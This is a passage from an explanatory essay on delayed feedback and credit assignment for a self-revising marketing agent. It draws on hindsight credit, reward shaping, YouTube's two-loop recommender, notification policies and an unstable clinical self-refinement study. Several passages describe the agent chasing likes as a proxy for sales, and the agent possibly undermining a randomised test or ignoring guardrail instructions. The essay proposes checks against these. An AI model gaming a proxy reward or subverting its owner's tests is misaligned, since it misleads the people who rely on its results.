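A slower decay extends credit to older posts, but it also spreads the credit over about a thousand posts, so each style's share depends mostly on how often the agent publishes it.

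Fast decay does the most harm just after a change of strategy. Suppose the agent makes ten demonstrations a day for a month and then switches to provocative posts. The demonstrations will still lead to about three more sales, which arrive ten days after the switch on average. The provocative posts get about half the credit for those sales with a decay of 0.99, and about nine-tenths with a decay of 0.9.

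The trace doesn't have to cover the whole month if the agent also learns the value of the states in between. Once the agent values an open trial at $20, a sign-up produces a surprise of $20 within two days, or twenty posts. At a decay of 0.99 per post, the post that led to the sign-up still has 82% of its credit. The later surprises, +$80 if the user buys and −$20 if not, average zero as long as the $20 estimate is right, but it was wrong for giveaways.

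If sales take ten days on average, why not give the credit to posts from ten days ago? Daley and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which the method applies each surprise to the state from a fixed number of steps earlier. They found that the estimates can move away from the truth without limit. In their example there are two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.4, the discount is 0.9 and the shift is one step. Start with estimates of 1 and −1. The first state's estimate is too high, so its own surprise is negative, −1.18 on average. But the method applies the next state's surprise instead, and the next state is usually the other one, whose surprise is positive. The average correction to the first state is

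$$0.9 \times (0.4 \times (-1.18) + 0.6 \times 1.18) = 0.21,$$

which raises an estimate that should fall. Daley and colleagues also prove that methods whose credit never increases with elapsed time do converge to the right values, so the preference for recent actions is more than a crude guess. The trouble comes from correcting predictions with other predictions. An agent that simply records each sale under the post that produced it can wait as long as it likes.

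### Working backwards from the result

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and asks how much it changes the odds that the agent had taken a given action. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, write the value of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, R_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_{t+k}\right].$$

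Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$, and $h_k$ is the probability that it had chosen $a$, given the reward that arrived $k$ steps later. If the reward gives no information about the earlier choice, the ratio is 1 for every action, and no action gets more credit than another. The method uses no decaying trace, and $\gamma$ can be 1.

Suppose half of the marketing agent's posts are demonstrations, half are provocative, and a link identifies the post behind each sale. Three quarters of sales then come from demonstrations. Dividing each style's share of sales by its share of posts gives a ratio of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for demonstrations and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for provocative posts. Multiplying these ratios by the average revenue of $2 per post gives the correct values, $3 and $1. The ratio also corrects for how often the agent uses each style. If only 5% of posts are demonstrations,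 they produce 14% of sales, but their ratio is 2.7.

The method can't replace the link, though. If the agent knows only that a sale arrived today, any of hundreds of posts could have caused it. The ratio for a demonstration published ten days ago then falls from 1.5 to about 1.002, and the agent would need an enormous log to detect such a small difference.

### Varying delay and noise separately

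An earlier hindsight method, COCOA, applied the ratio only to rewards that came after the current step. It credited immediate rewards in full to the action just taken, so random immediate rewards made its updates very noisy. Ramesh and colleagues apply the ratio to immediate rewards too, and call the result Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA).

The test was a game where a fruit falls for 39 steps and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The agent earns 1 for a catch and loses 1 for a miss. Two settings control the difficulty. The paddle freezes after the first $L$ steps, so a small $L$ means a long wait between the last useful move and the result. At every step before the last, the agent also gets a random reward of $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$ that doesn't depend on its moves.

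| | Early freeze ($L = 4$) | No early freeze ($L = 40$) |
|---|---|---|
| High noise ($\kappa = 1.5$) | R-HCA does well, and the standard method fails almost entirely | The standard method is competitive with R-HCA |
| Low noise ($\kappa = 0.5$) | Across nearly all values of $L$, the standard method is strongest | The standard method is strongest |

The standard method was an actor-critic, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward. It used traces with $\lambda = 0.8$, which almost vanish after 35 steps. Yet it was usually the best method when there was little noise, presumably because its value estimates still assigned credit across the delay. R-HCA's advantage depended on having both long delays and heavy noise.

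The standard method also learned to balance a pole slightly faster, and it did far better than all the hindsight methods in a simulated moon landing. Rewards in the landing task depend on speed, tilt and leg contact, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect this combination makes it hard to infer which action earned a given reward.

These simulations are small, with ten runs per method, but they vary delay and noise independently, so they are good evidence about when hindsight helps. The marketing agent has both problems, since sales are late and rare. Its likes are not random noise, though, because provocative posts cause more of them. If likes count as reward, an accurate hindsight method will credit those posts, and better credit assignment won't fix this because the reward itself includes the wrong thing.

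Hindsight also requires knowing which policy the agent was using when it acted. For a sale from the period when half the posts were demonstrations, dividing 0.75 by today's share of 5% gives a ratio of 15 instead of 1.5, and the agent would value a demonstration at $30. Ramesh and colleagues say that hindsight models typically train only on the latest data, because the correct prediction changes with the policy. Sales take a month to arrive, so all of the marketing agent's complete records are old, and it has to log its policy's probabilities when it chooses each post.

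For agents built on language models, $h$ is harder to estimate because the possible actions are all the texts the model could write. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces HCAPO to estimate it. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), HCAPO runs the language model a second time with the outcome added to its input, whereas the classical approach trains a separate model on past actions. HCAPO's approach requires less data, but a language model told that a post led to a sale may rate the post as persuasive for that reason alone.

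### Lessons that stay open

The same problem arises for the many agents that learn by writing notes instead of adjusting weights. According to *Beyond Heuristics* (2025), the usefulness of storing or deleting a memory is often delayed, indirect and uncertain, yet most systems decide using fixed rules based on criteria such as how recent or similar an entry is. The marketing agent could handle late sales as follows.

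1. When it publishes a post, it logs the strategy version, the probability with which that version chose the style, the lessons in use and a forecast of the post's sales.
2. It marks the outcome as open, which is different from zero.
3. When a sale or refund arrives, it adds the result to the record of the original post, whatever the current strategy is.
4. It then recalculates the value of every version and lesson that the post had used.

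Parts of this exist already. The agent in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) chooses among several methods of drawing guidance from its past attempts. After each task, it logs which one it used and the result, such as a success with a score of 0.80 after a deduction of 0.20. It then discards the guidance text but uses the log to choose a method next time. Each entry is complete when the agent writes it, because the result is known when the task ends.

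Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, describe a system, StepLearn, that does keep lessons open. After an informative step, it drafts a lesson that states when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. One copy guides the agent for the rest of the current task. The other goes into a store that the agent can't see. When the agent later does something the lesson covers, StepLearn fixes the lesson's prediction before the action and compares it with what happens. The result can support the lesson, contradict it or leave the trial unresolved. Missing feedback doesn't count as a failure, nor does a reward of zero partway through a task, and unresolved trials count neither for nor against the lesson. (The next section covers when to accept a lesson permanently.)

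With GPT-5-mini as the agent, StepLearn completed 59.9% of web tasks and 84.0% of simulated household tasks, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for the best competing method. The web tasks allowed at most 25 actions, so the evidence covers lessons that can be checked quickly. A lesson about sales would have to remain unverified through at least thirty nightly revisions.

The memory system by Tang and colleagues marks each step's value as pending until feedback arrives or a time limit passes. It then fills in the values backwards from the end of the task. The last step gets the final score $R$, and each earlier step $t$ gets

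$$V_t = \alpha_t R + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\gamma V_{t+1}.$$

The weight $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, reflects how concrete and informative a language model judges the agent's own comment on that step to be. In Tang and colleagues' example, an agent tries to install a software package, fails, and notes that a system library is missing. Its next attempt succeeds, and the user's feedback converts to a score of 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the failed attempt gets

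$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.776,$$

nearly as much as the success, because it revealed the problem. If every $\alpha$ were zero, a step $d$ places before the end would get $0.9^d R$, the same fading credit as a trace. A step with $\alpha = 0.7$ gets at least 70% of a positive score however early it came.

Tang and colleagues also ran the system with uniform credit in place of these weights. Success rates fell in all five kinds of task, by 4.6 to 7.7 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 288 test tasks in total, which would mean 115 successes with uniform credit and 133 with the weights. That gap is only about one and a half standard errors, although the consistent direction is encouraging. The comparison tests how to divide the score, but not whether waiting for it helps.

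The time limit matters more when outcomes are slow. A three-day limit would expire before the sale for most posts that eventually make one, while a thirty-day limit would expire too early for few of them. The agent also needs a rule for late corrections. In Tang and colleagues' system, a user who rejects an earlier result extends the earlier episode, so the new evidence revises the steps that produced that result. Likewise, a refund on day 40 should lower the value of the post that made the sale, not the posts from day 40.

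### Tracking links and random assignment

A tracking link shows which post a buyer came through, but not whether the buyer would have paid anyway. It also misses buyers who reach the shop without clicking it.

The owner could measure the posts' effect by randomly choosing who sees them. A public feed rarely allows this, but a mailing list or paid promotion may. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen people receive the posts and 40 of them buy, 25 through a link. Of another 10,000 who don't receive the posts, 30 buy. The best estimate is that the posts caused 10 sales, the difference in total sales between the groups, even though 25 came through links.

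The estimate is also very noisy, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{40 + 30} = 8.4$ sales, so the true effect could easily be zero. The owner would need about 28,000 people in each group for the same effect per person to reach two standard errors. The agent can learn from links every day, and an occasional randomised test can show how far to trust them. If the larger test confirmed the estimate, the agent could count each linked sale as 0.4 of a sale, at least for similar posts.

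On a public feed, the agent can still randomise the style of each post so that demonstrations don't do better just because the agent saves them for busy hours. This makes the comparison of linked sales fairer, but it doesn't recover sales that bypass the link. Hindsight ratios can also attribute the effect of a busy hour to the post if the agent's choice depends on the hour and the log doesn't record it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their backfilled values are heuristic and don't guarantee that a promoted procedure would cause success.

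### Early rewards that the agent pays back

If the agent can follow each trial to its end, it can use early signals as reward without changing what it should ultimately prefer. Ng, Harada and Russell proposed the method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of

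$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a state's potential on arriving and pays it back on leaving. Over a path of $T$ steps, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't change. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this without assumptions about the task.

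Give an open trial a potential of $20 and everything else zero, with $\gamma = 1$. A sign-up earns $20. If the user pays, the agent gets $100 and returns the $20, for a total of $100. If the user lets the trial lapse, the agent returns the $20 and ends with nothing. A user who cancels and restarts a trial five times earns it nothing extra. Compare this with a plain bonus of $20 per trial, which the agent keeps:

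| Per 100 posts | Sales revenue | With a plain bonus | With a potential, after all trials end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (15 trials, 3 sales) | $300 | $600 | $300 |
| Giveaways (30 trials, 0.3 sales) | $30 | $630 | $30 |

A bonus per like has the same fault as a bonus per trial. If the bonus is above $0.05 per like, so that a $100 sale is worth fewer than 2,000 likes, the provocative style stays ahead permanently because the bonus is never deducted. To turn the bonus into a potential, the agent would have to deduct each post's like bonus when it closes the post's record on day 30.

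Shaping can speed up learning, but it often doesn't. Wiewiora proves that, for several common learning methods, it has the same effect as starting with higher estimates for states with higher potential. The owner could instead start the agent with an estimate of about $20 for an open trial and let it correct the figure from results. Learning can also be slow if the agent's other starting estimates are badly chosen. Müller and Kudenko gave such an agent a perfect potential in a 25-by-25 grid, and it still failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot learning has relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

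Müller and Kudenko point out that the guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, even if the designer has cut the episode short. Suppose the marketing agent scores each post after two days. If it keeps the $20 for trials that are still open, giveaways score highest, as they do with a plain bonus. If it subtracts the $20, as the theorem requires, the trials add nothing and the score includes only the few sales from the first two days. So potential-based shaping can't settle a choice that the agent has to make on day 2.

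## Giving the slow outcome the final say

The marketing agent has to write tomorrow's posts tonight, however much it knows about sales, but it can settle its strategy later. The owner can let the agent use likes, trial sign-ups and forecasts to choose changes to try on some of its posts, and use only sales to decide which changes last. A lasting change is one that later revisions build on, such as a standing instruction, retrained weights or a bigger regular share of posts for one style.

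A misleading fast signal then does less damage. If provocative posts get more likes, the agent tests them against its current style and drops them when they bring in few sales, so the signal wastes a test but doesn't change the agent's strategy.

The agent can test only a few of its proposals, though, so the fast signal still matters for choosing which ones to test. A comparison takes 390 posts in each of two styles. At ten posts a day, the agent can finish four comparisons a year, but it can make 365 nightly proposals. Suppose one proposal in ten would raise sales, and each comparison gives the right answer. An agent that picks four proposals at random has a 34% chance of finding an improvement that year. If the fast signal is informative enough that one in five of the proposals it picks is good, the chance rises to 59%. If the signal is misleading and only one in twenty is good, the chance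 falls to 19%.

### YouTube's two loops

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a division of this kind in a system they built at Google for YouTube. Gemini language models propose changes to the model that ranks videos, write the code, train the changed model and test it on live viewers.

The system has an objective on two levels:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{proxy}}(D; \theta, \Phi), \qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi M(\theta^*(\Phi)) \ \text{ subject to } \ G(\Phi) \le C.$$

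The formula on the left describes ordinary training, which finds the ranking model's weights $\theta$ that give the lowest error $L_{\text{proxy}}$ on the logs $D$ of what viewers did. $\Phi$ is everything engineers normally choose before training, including the training algorithm, network structure and reward definition. The formula on the right describes the search for the $\Phi$ whose trained model does best on $M$, the company's main business metrics, while keeping the constrained quantities $G$, such as training cost, within a limit $C$. Google can measure $M$ only by showing the model's recommendations to viewers and waiting days or weeks.

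For the marketing agent, the lower-level problem would be to write posts that score well under a given rule, and the upper-level problem would be to find the scoring rule that leads to the most sales. If rewarding likes produces few sales, the upper level can remove likes from the rule.

An "offline agent" runs the fast loop. Every five minutes it proposes changes, starts training jobs or scores the results on stored data. It scores changes to the training algorithm or the network by the model's error. Error can't be used to compare rewards, because changing the reward changes what the error measures. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. So for new rewards the agent searches viewers' logs for promising signals, then scores each candidate by a measure such as how well the trained model's predictions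 match long watches. This measure is still a proxy, but it stays the same whichever reward is proposed.

An "online agent" runs the slow loop once a day. It ranks every candidate so far and keeps the best few in live tests. It trains each new entry, assigns viewers to it and collects the business metrics. When a candidate drops out of the ranking, the agent ends its test.

Both agents read an experiment journal that lists every configuration tried, its offline error and any live results. The offline agent is instructed to lower the offline error in regions that have also done well live. From the journal, it can learn that a certain kind of change reduces this error without improving the business metrics. Without the journal, a gate would reject a bad proposal and might receive a very similar one the next day.

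The online agent's instructions also contain guardrails, such as not letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%. A language model can fail to follow an instruction, so a separate program that ends any test that exceeds the limit would be safer. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end.

### What the live tests found

Wang and colleagues report these changes, with 95% confidence intervals. A "surface" is a part of YouTube that shows recommendations. The first seven were on a main surface and the last two on another.

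| Change | Effect on the YouTube-level metric | Effect on the surface's metric |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
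| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward definition | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Other surface: new training algorithm | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Other surface: new network structure | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

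The percentage gains are small, as most are on a mature product. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface metric. The two changes that made training faster were meant to do so without reducing quality.

Six of the nine changes produced a detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, and eight produced one for their own surface. Refining the gated structure clearly raised its surface's metric but produced no detectable gain across YouTube, possibly because it drew viewing from elsewhere on the site. Even within the slow loop, then, a site-wide metric is closer to the goal than a metric for one surface.

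The retuned reward settings are the best sign that the slow loop is useful. Engineers had tried for months to find settings that improved both metrics. The online agent found some in two weeks by adjusting four numbers, guided only by live results rather than an offline score. But this is one case, and nobody compared the engineers and the agent in a side-by-side test.

No experiment removed the slow loop. Wang and colleagues tested the offline agent with a smaller language model, with different instructions and with less of the journal, but judged these versions by offline error. The agent did much worse without any of the journal's history than with all of it, so the journal helps the fast loop reduce offline error. These tests don't show whether the live results lead to better launches. Google could find out by letting the offline agent launch its own top candidates on part of the traffic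 and comparing them with the online agent's choices.

A system that runs many tests will also approve some changes by luck. In 100 live tests of changes that did nothing, two or three would still show a significant gain. The new reward's effect on its surface is about seven standard errors from zero, so luck is unlikely to explain it, but luck could account for part of the smaller YouTube-level gains. A repeat test on fresh traffic would correct for this.

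The final measures are business metrics that the paper doesn't identify. Wang and colleagues describe the true goal as viewers' long-term satisfaction. A test lasting days or weeks can only approximate this, because it ends too early to detect viewers tiring of YouTube after a year.

### Reserving posts for exploration

YouTube has billions of users to divide among its tests, while the marketing agent has ten posts a day. The owner can guarantee the slow outcome some evidence by reserving a share $f$ of posts for a style that the agent would otherwise neglect. The neglected style then gets its 390 posts in

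$$\frac{390}{10f} = \frac{39}{f} \text{ days}.$$

The number of sales lost by waiting depends on which style turns out to be better. Suppose the styles differ by two sales per 100 posts, and the agent keeps each style's share of posts the same for thirty more days while the last sales come in.

| Share reserved | Days to publish 390 posts | Sales lost if the neglected style is better | Sales lost if it is worse |
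|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 | 11 | 11 |
| 20% | 195 | 36 | 9 |
| 5% | 780 | 154 | 8 |

Giving the test a small share of posts saves very little. Testing a worse style takes 390 posts whether they are spread over 78 days or 780, so it loses about eight sales either way, plus a few during the final wait. But if the neglected style is better, the agent keeps making the wrong kind of post for most of the test.

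The owner should usually test a serious candidate at an equal share of the posts, so that the test finishes quickly. A smaller share makes sense when the new style might do lasting harm, because then the owner can stop before many people have seen it. The reserved share also has to cover every neglected style. If four of them divide 20% of the posts, each gets 5% and needs 780 days, and a test that long assumes that the market stays the same for over two years.

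A forecast based on trial sign-ups needs only 70 posts of each style, or 35 days at a 20% share, if trials from both styles convert at similar rates. The owner could use it to end hopeless tests early and run the full 390 posts only when a change is about to become permanent.

The agent must not be able to reduce the reserved share when likes are low. A simple program can pick each post's style at random and record the choice before the agent starts writing. The agent could still undermine the test by arguing with the reader in a post that should be a demonstration, so someone has to check a sample of the posts.

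### When extra messages look free

How often to post is harder to test than what to post, because the harm from one extra message is small, late and rarely recorded. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, explain how this affected phone notifications at Twitter. They define the value of a policy as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the user opens notification $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the current notification counts. Nobody can open a notification that Twitter didn't send, while even a dull one has some chance, so the best policy is always to send it. Users who get annoyed may later ignore notifications or turn them off, but this objective leaves those losses out.

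Including the losses in the objective isn't enough if they are too rare to measure. Suppose an extra message has a 2% chance of being opened and a 1 in 2,000 chance of making the user unsubscribe, and a user who unsubscribes would otherwise have opened 60 more messages. The expected loss is 60/2,000 = 0.03 opens, which is more than the 0.02 gained. But if the company sends 1,000 extra messages as a test, it will see about 20 opens, and there is a 61% chance that nobody unsubscribes, in which case the agent would learn to send more messages.

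Netflix ran into this problem with the notification system it described in June 2026, in which a slow policy sets how often a member gets messages and a fast policy picks which messages to send. Negative feedback was so sparse that extra messages seemed to do no harm, so Netflix added an explicit penalty for sending them. In the example above, a penalty of 0.03 opens per message would make the agent send only messages with more than a 3% chance of being opened. Netflix's system is an example of how to build in such a penalty, but Netflix gave no effect size, so it is unclear how much the penalty helps.

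Someone has to choose the penalty for each message, and a wrong choice can make the agent send too many messages or too few. Twitter used cruder limits. It capped daily notifications for each type of user, and one version of its system also required a minimum predicted chance that the user would open the notification. Engineers found these minimums by running experiments, which took so much work that they rarely reran them after the rest of the system changed.

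O'Brien and colleagues replaced the minimum with a model of how users change. It counts how many notifications in a row a user has opened or ignored, and estimates how that streak changes the chance that the user opens the next one. The policy can then weigh an open today against opens it may lose over the following days. In a live experiment, this policy sent fewer notifications than the existing system and had a higher open rate, with the same level of engagement on Twitter.

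Most of the model's data came from a policy that sent every notification, and the logs had no record of occasions when the system had held one back. Like a marketing agent that has stopped making demonstrations, Twitter therefore had little direct evidence about the effect of withholding notifications. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that opens aren't the final goal, because a user can open a notification and get nothing from it.

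### Lessons on probation

An agent that writes its lessons down can also treat each one as provisional. StepLearn, the system that lets a new lesson guide the current task while a hidden copy waits for evidence, has an explicit rule for when to trust that copy. Let $n$ be the number of later tasks that gave a clear verdict on the lesson and $n^+$ the number that supported it. Zhao and colleagues promote the lesson to permanent memory if

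$$n^+ \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad n^+ \ge 0.67\,n.$$

Two supporting verdicts out of two are enough, as are three out of four, but two out of three fall just short. The system rejects a lesson when at least two verdicts contradict it and they outnumber the supporting ones. A task that helped produce or refine the lesson can't count as evidence for it, and no task counts more than once, however often the lesson came up.

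This test is fairly lenient, since a prediction that comes true half the time by chance has a 25% probability of passing its first two trials. StepLearn therefore keeps monitoring lessons after promotion and stops using those that seem unhelpful. When Zhao and colleagues turned off this kind of monitoring, success rates fell by 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points across two sets of tasks and two language models. In one of these runs, success dropped from 81% in the fourth round to 68% in the fifth.

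Using lessons immediately also helped. When the agent couldn't use a new lesson during the task that produced it, success rates fell by 0.9 to 6.6 points. The full system beat the strongest competing method in all four settings. With the open model Qwen, it completed 57.8% of web tasks and 88.1% of household tasks, compared with 55.6% and 83.9%.

The experiments show that provisional use and later monitoring help, but none removed the promotion rule itself, so they don't show how much it helps to wait before trusting a lesson permanently. The lessons also make modest predictions. In one example from a shopping site, the lesson is to click the account link, and the predicted effects are that the page's URL changes and the agent gets closer to its goal. The agent can check this within seconds, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that the advice made the task succeed. Zhao and colleagues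 leave validating the lessons' causal usefulness to future work.

The marketing agent would have to base each verdict on a batch of posts rather than a single post. If each post counted as one verdict, 97 out of 100 demonstrations would contradict the lesson that demonstrations sell. A batch could be 100 posts of each style with complete sales records. Demonstrations would outsell provocative posts in 78% of such batches, tie in 13% and lose in 9%. If ties don't count as verdicts, the first two verdicts have an 80% chance of both supporting the right lesson and a 1% chance of both supporting the opposite one. Without ties, reaching two verdicts takes 40 days of posting plus the wait for the last sales.

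A single striking case can mislead an agent even when the agent knows the outcome. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system for learning prescribing rules that guards against this. One group of agents records errors case by case, and another agent changes the memory only if the same pattern recurs across patients. Otherwise the system could base a rule for everyone on one unusual patient. The marketing agent runs the same risk when one post happens to sell three units.

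### A self-refining agent that got worse

Frequent revision can do damage even when the agent has the true answers. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their system, Pythia, starts with only the name of a symptom and learns to detect it in doctors' notes. It classifies 200 notes, compares the results with clinicians' labels, critiques its errors and uses the critiques to rewrite its own instructions. It did this seven times for each of three symptoms, and the researchers checked every version on another 200 notes.

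They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1 on new notes, first iteration | F1 on new notes, seventh iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Brain fog from Long COVID | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When looking for brain fog, the system swung between finding every case and finding none. When it tightened the instructions to avoid false alarms, it missed real cases, and when it loosened them to recover those cases, it raised too many false alarms. Two of the seven versions found no cases but still classified about 95% to 97% of the notes correctly because almost nobody had the symptom, so accuracy alone would have hidden the failure. Pythia has a rule for returning to the previous version when F1 falls, but such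 a rule works only if the score it uses is reliable.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that redirected the system when a revision brought no improvement. This raised the brain-fog score to 0.47 on the notes used for refinement, but the score on new notes was zero. The second was a selector that let all seven rounds finish and then kept the version with the best score on the refinement notes. This avoided the collapses, and the selected versions scored 0.25 for brain fog, 0.72 for chest pain and 0.75 for shortness of breath on new notes.

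The selector chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds did not improve the result. For brain fog, it missed the second iteration, which would have scored higher, at 0.44. Even a fair test can pick the wrong version when a symptom is rare. A word list that flagged every note scored 0.058 on brain fog, which is the score that six true cases in 200 notes would give. Finding or missing one case therefore changes the share of cases found by 17 percentage points. The study is good evidence that self-refinement can become unstable, but it has too few brain-fog cases to establish which remedy is better in general. The score for shortness of breath also fell by a larger fraction than the score for chest pain, a rarer symptom, which does not fit the paper's suggestion that the damage was worse for rarer symptoms.

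Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) concludes that developers should let a chaotic process run and then pick the best result. This does little harm when the bad versions only read stored notes. A bad version of the marketing agent publishes posts, so every failed round would lose the owner sales and annoy readers. The agent can still use the safer part of the approach, which is to keep its old versions and go back to one that sold better. But at three sales per 100 posts, it has the same problem as the brain-fog detector, because nearly every post sells nothing, whichever version wrote it.

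### Gates, vetoes, weights and slower updates

An owner who wants sales to count for more has four broad options. A gate makes a change permanent only after the slow outcome supports it. A veto blocks a change that breaks a rule or causes a specified harm. The owner can also put less weight on likes or have the agent update less often.

| Method | Cost | How it fails | If no outcome ever arrives |
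|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Hundreds of posts per decision and weeks of waiting | Rejects good changes or accepts useless ones by chance | Nothing becomes permanent |
| Veto | Some good ideas, and a person's time if a person decides | Misses rare or disguised harms | Only rules that someone can check beforehand still work |
| Lower weight on likes | Almost nothing to set up | Likes still decide while sales are missing | Likes decide everything |
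| Slower updates | Old mistakes last longer | The agent may still decide before it has enough sales | The agent makes the same mistake later |

A gate gives the slow outcome the most authority, and its errors depend on how strict it is. If the marketing agent requires a lead of two standard errors after 390 posts in each style, it will reject about half of the changes that really add two sales per 100 posts. A useless change has a 2.3% chance of passing. The chance that at least one useless change passes in a year is 9% if the agent tests four of them and 50% if it tests thirty. A system that tests many ideas needs a stricter gate or a second test before it makes a change permanent.

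The owner can veto a false claim before the post goes out, but a veto based on results comes later and can miss a lot of harm. Suppose buyers normally return 5% of purchases and a new style of demonstration triples that to 15%. By the end of a 390-post test, the new style has made about 12 sales, and there is a 14% chance that none of them is returned, so a lack of returns would be weak evidence that the style is harmless.

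Reducing the weight on likes is the easiest change, but it helps only once both styles have recorded sales. Likes can then help choose between styles with similar sales without outweighing a clear difference in sales.

Slower updates do part of what a gate does, because more sales have time to arrive before each decision. Suppose the agent uses the earlier weights, under which one sale counts as much as 5,000 likes, and divides its posts equally between demonstrations and provocative posts for a month before its first revision. About two thirds of the eventual sales will be in by then. On average, demonstrations will score about 112 points and provocative posts 84, compared with 10 and 50 on the first night. But with only 150 posts of each style, the agent would still choose provocative posts about 40% of the time. Waiting another month for the last sales would reduce this to roughly 27%.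 Slower updates also delay repairs that don't need sales data, such as fixing a broken link, so the owner should exempt those.

These methods work better together. The marketing agent could check every post against a few firm rules, use likes and trials to choose candidates, reserve half its posts for one test at a time, and change its standing instructions only after the sales results arrive.

### When no outcome arrives

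A gate that never receives evidence leaves the agent with its starting strategy, and that strategy may not sell anything either. The owner can decide beforehand how long to continue. Suppose each post costs $0.50 in computing and review. A hundred posts then cost $50, so the agent needs at least one $100 sale per 200 posts to break even. At exactly that rate, the chance of no sale in 600 posts is

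$$0.995^{600} = 0.05.$$

If the agent has sold nothing after 600 posts and a thirty-day wait for the last results, 90 days in all, it is probably losing money. The loop should then stop and ask the owner what to change, such as the product or the price. Continuing to use likes as the score would only make the posts more popular. For other sales rates $r$, the number of posts to make before stopping is roughly $3/r$.

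The owner can also stop the loop too early. A product with a long buying cycle might make its first sale on day 100, so the waiting period has to fit the product. Before stopping the loop, the owner should also check that a broken tracking link isn't hiding sales.

Some outcomes never appear in the agent's records, such as whether a post misled someone who bought nothing, so a person has to judge the posts. But reviewing every post takes a lot of time, about ten hours a month for ten posts a day at two minutes each.

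The owner can limit the work by giving every provisional change an expiry date. If neither sales nor a person has confirmed the change by then, the agent returns to the last version that passed a test, so the latest popular idea doesn't become permanent by default. If nobody has time to review the changes, the owner should freeze the strategy. A frozen agent will fall behind as the market changes, so the owner still has to decide from time to time whether it is worth running.
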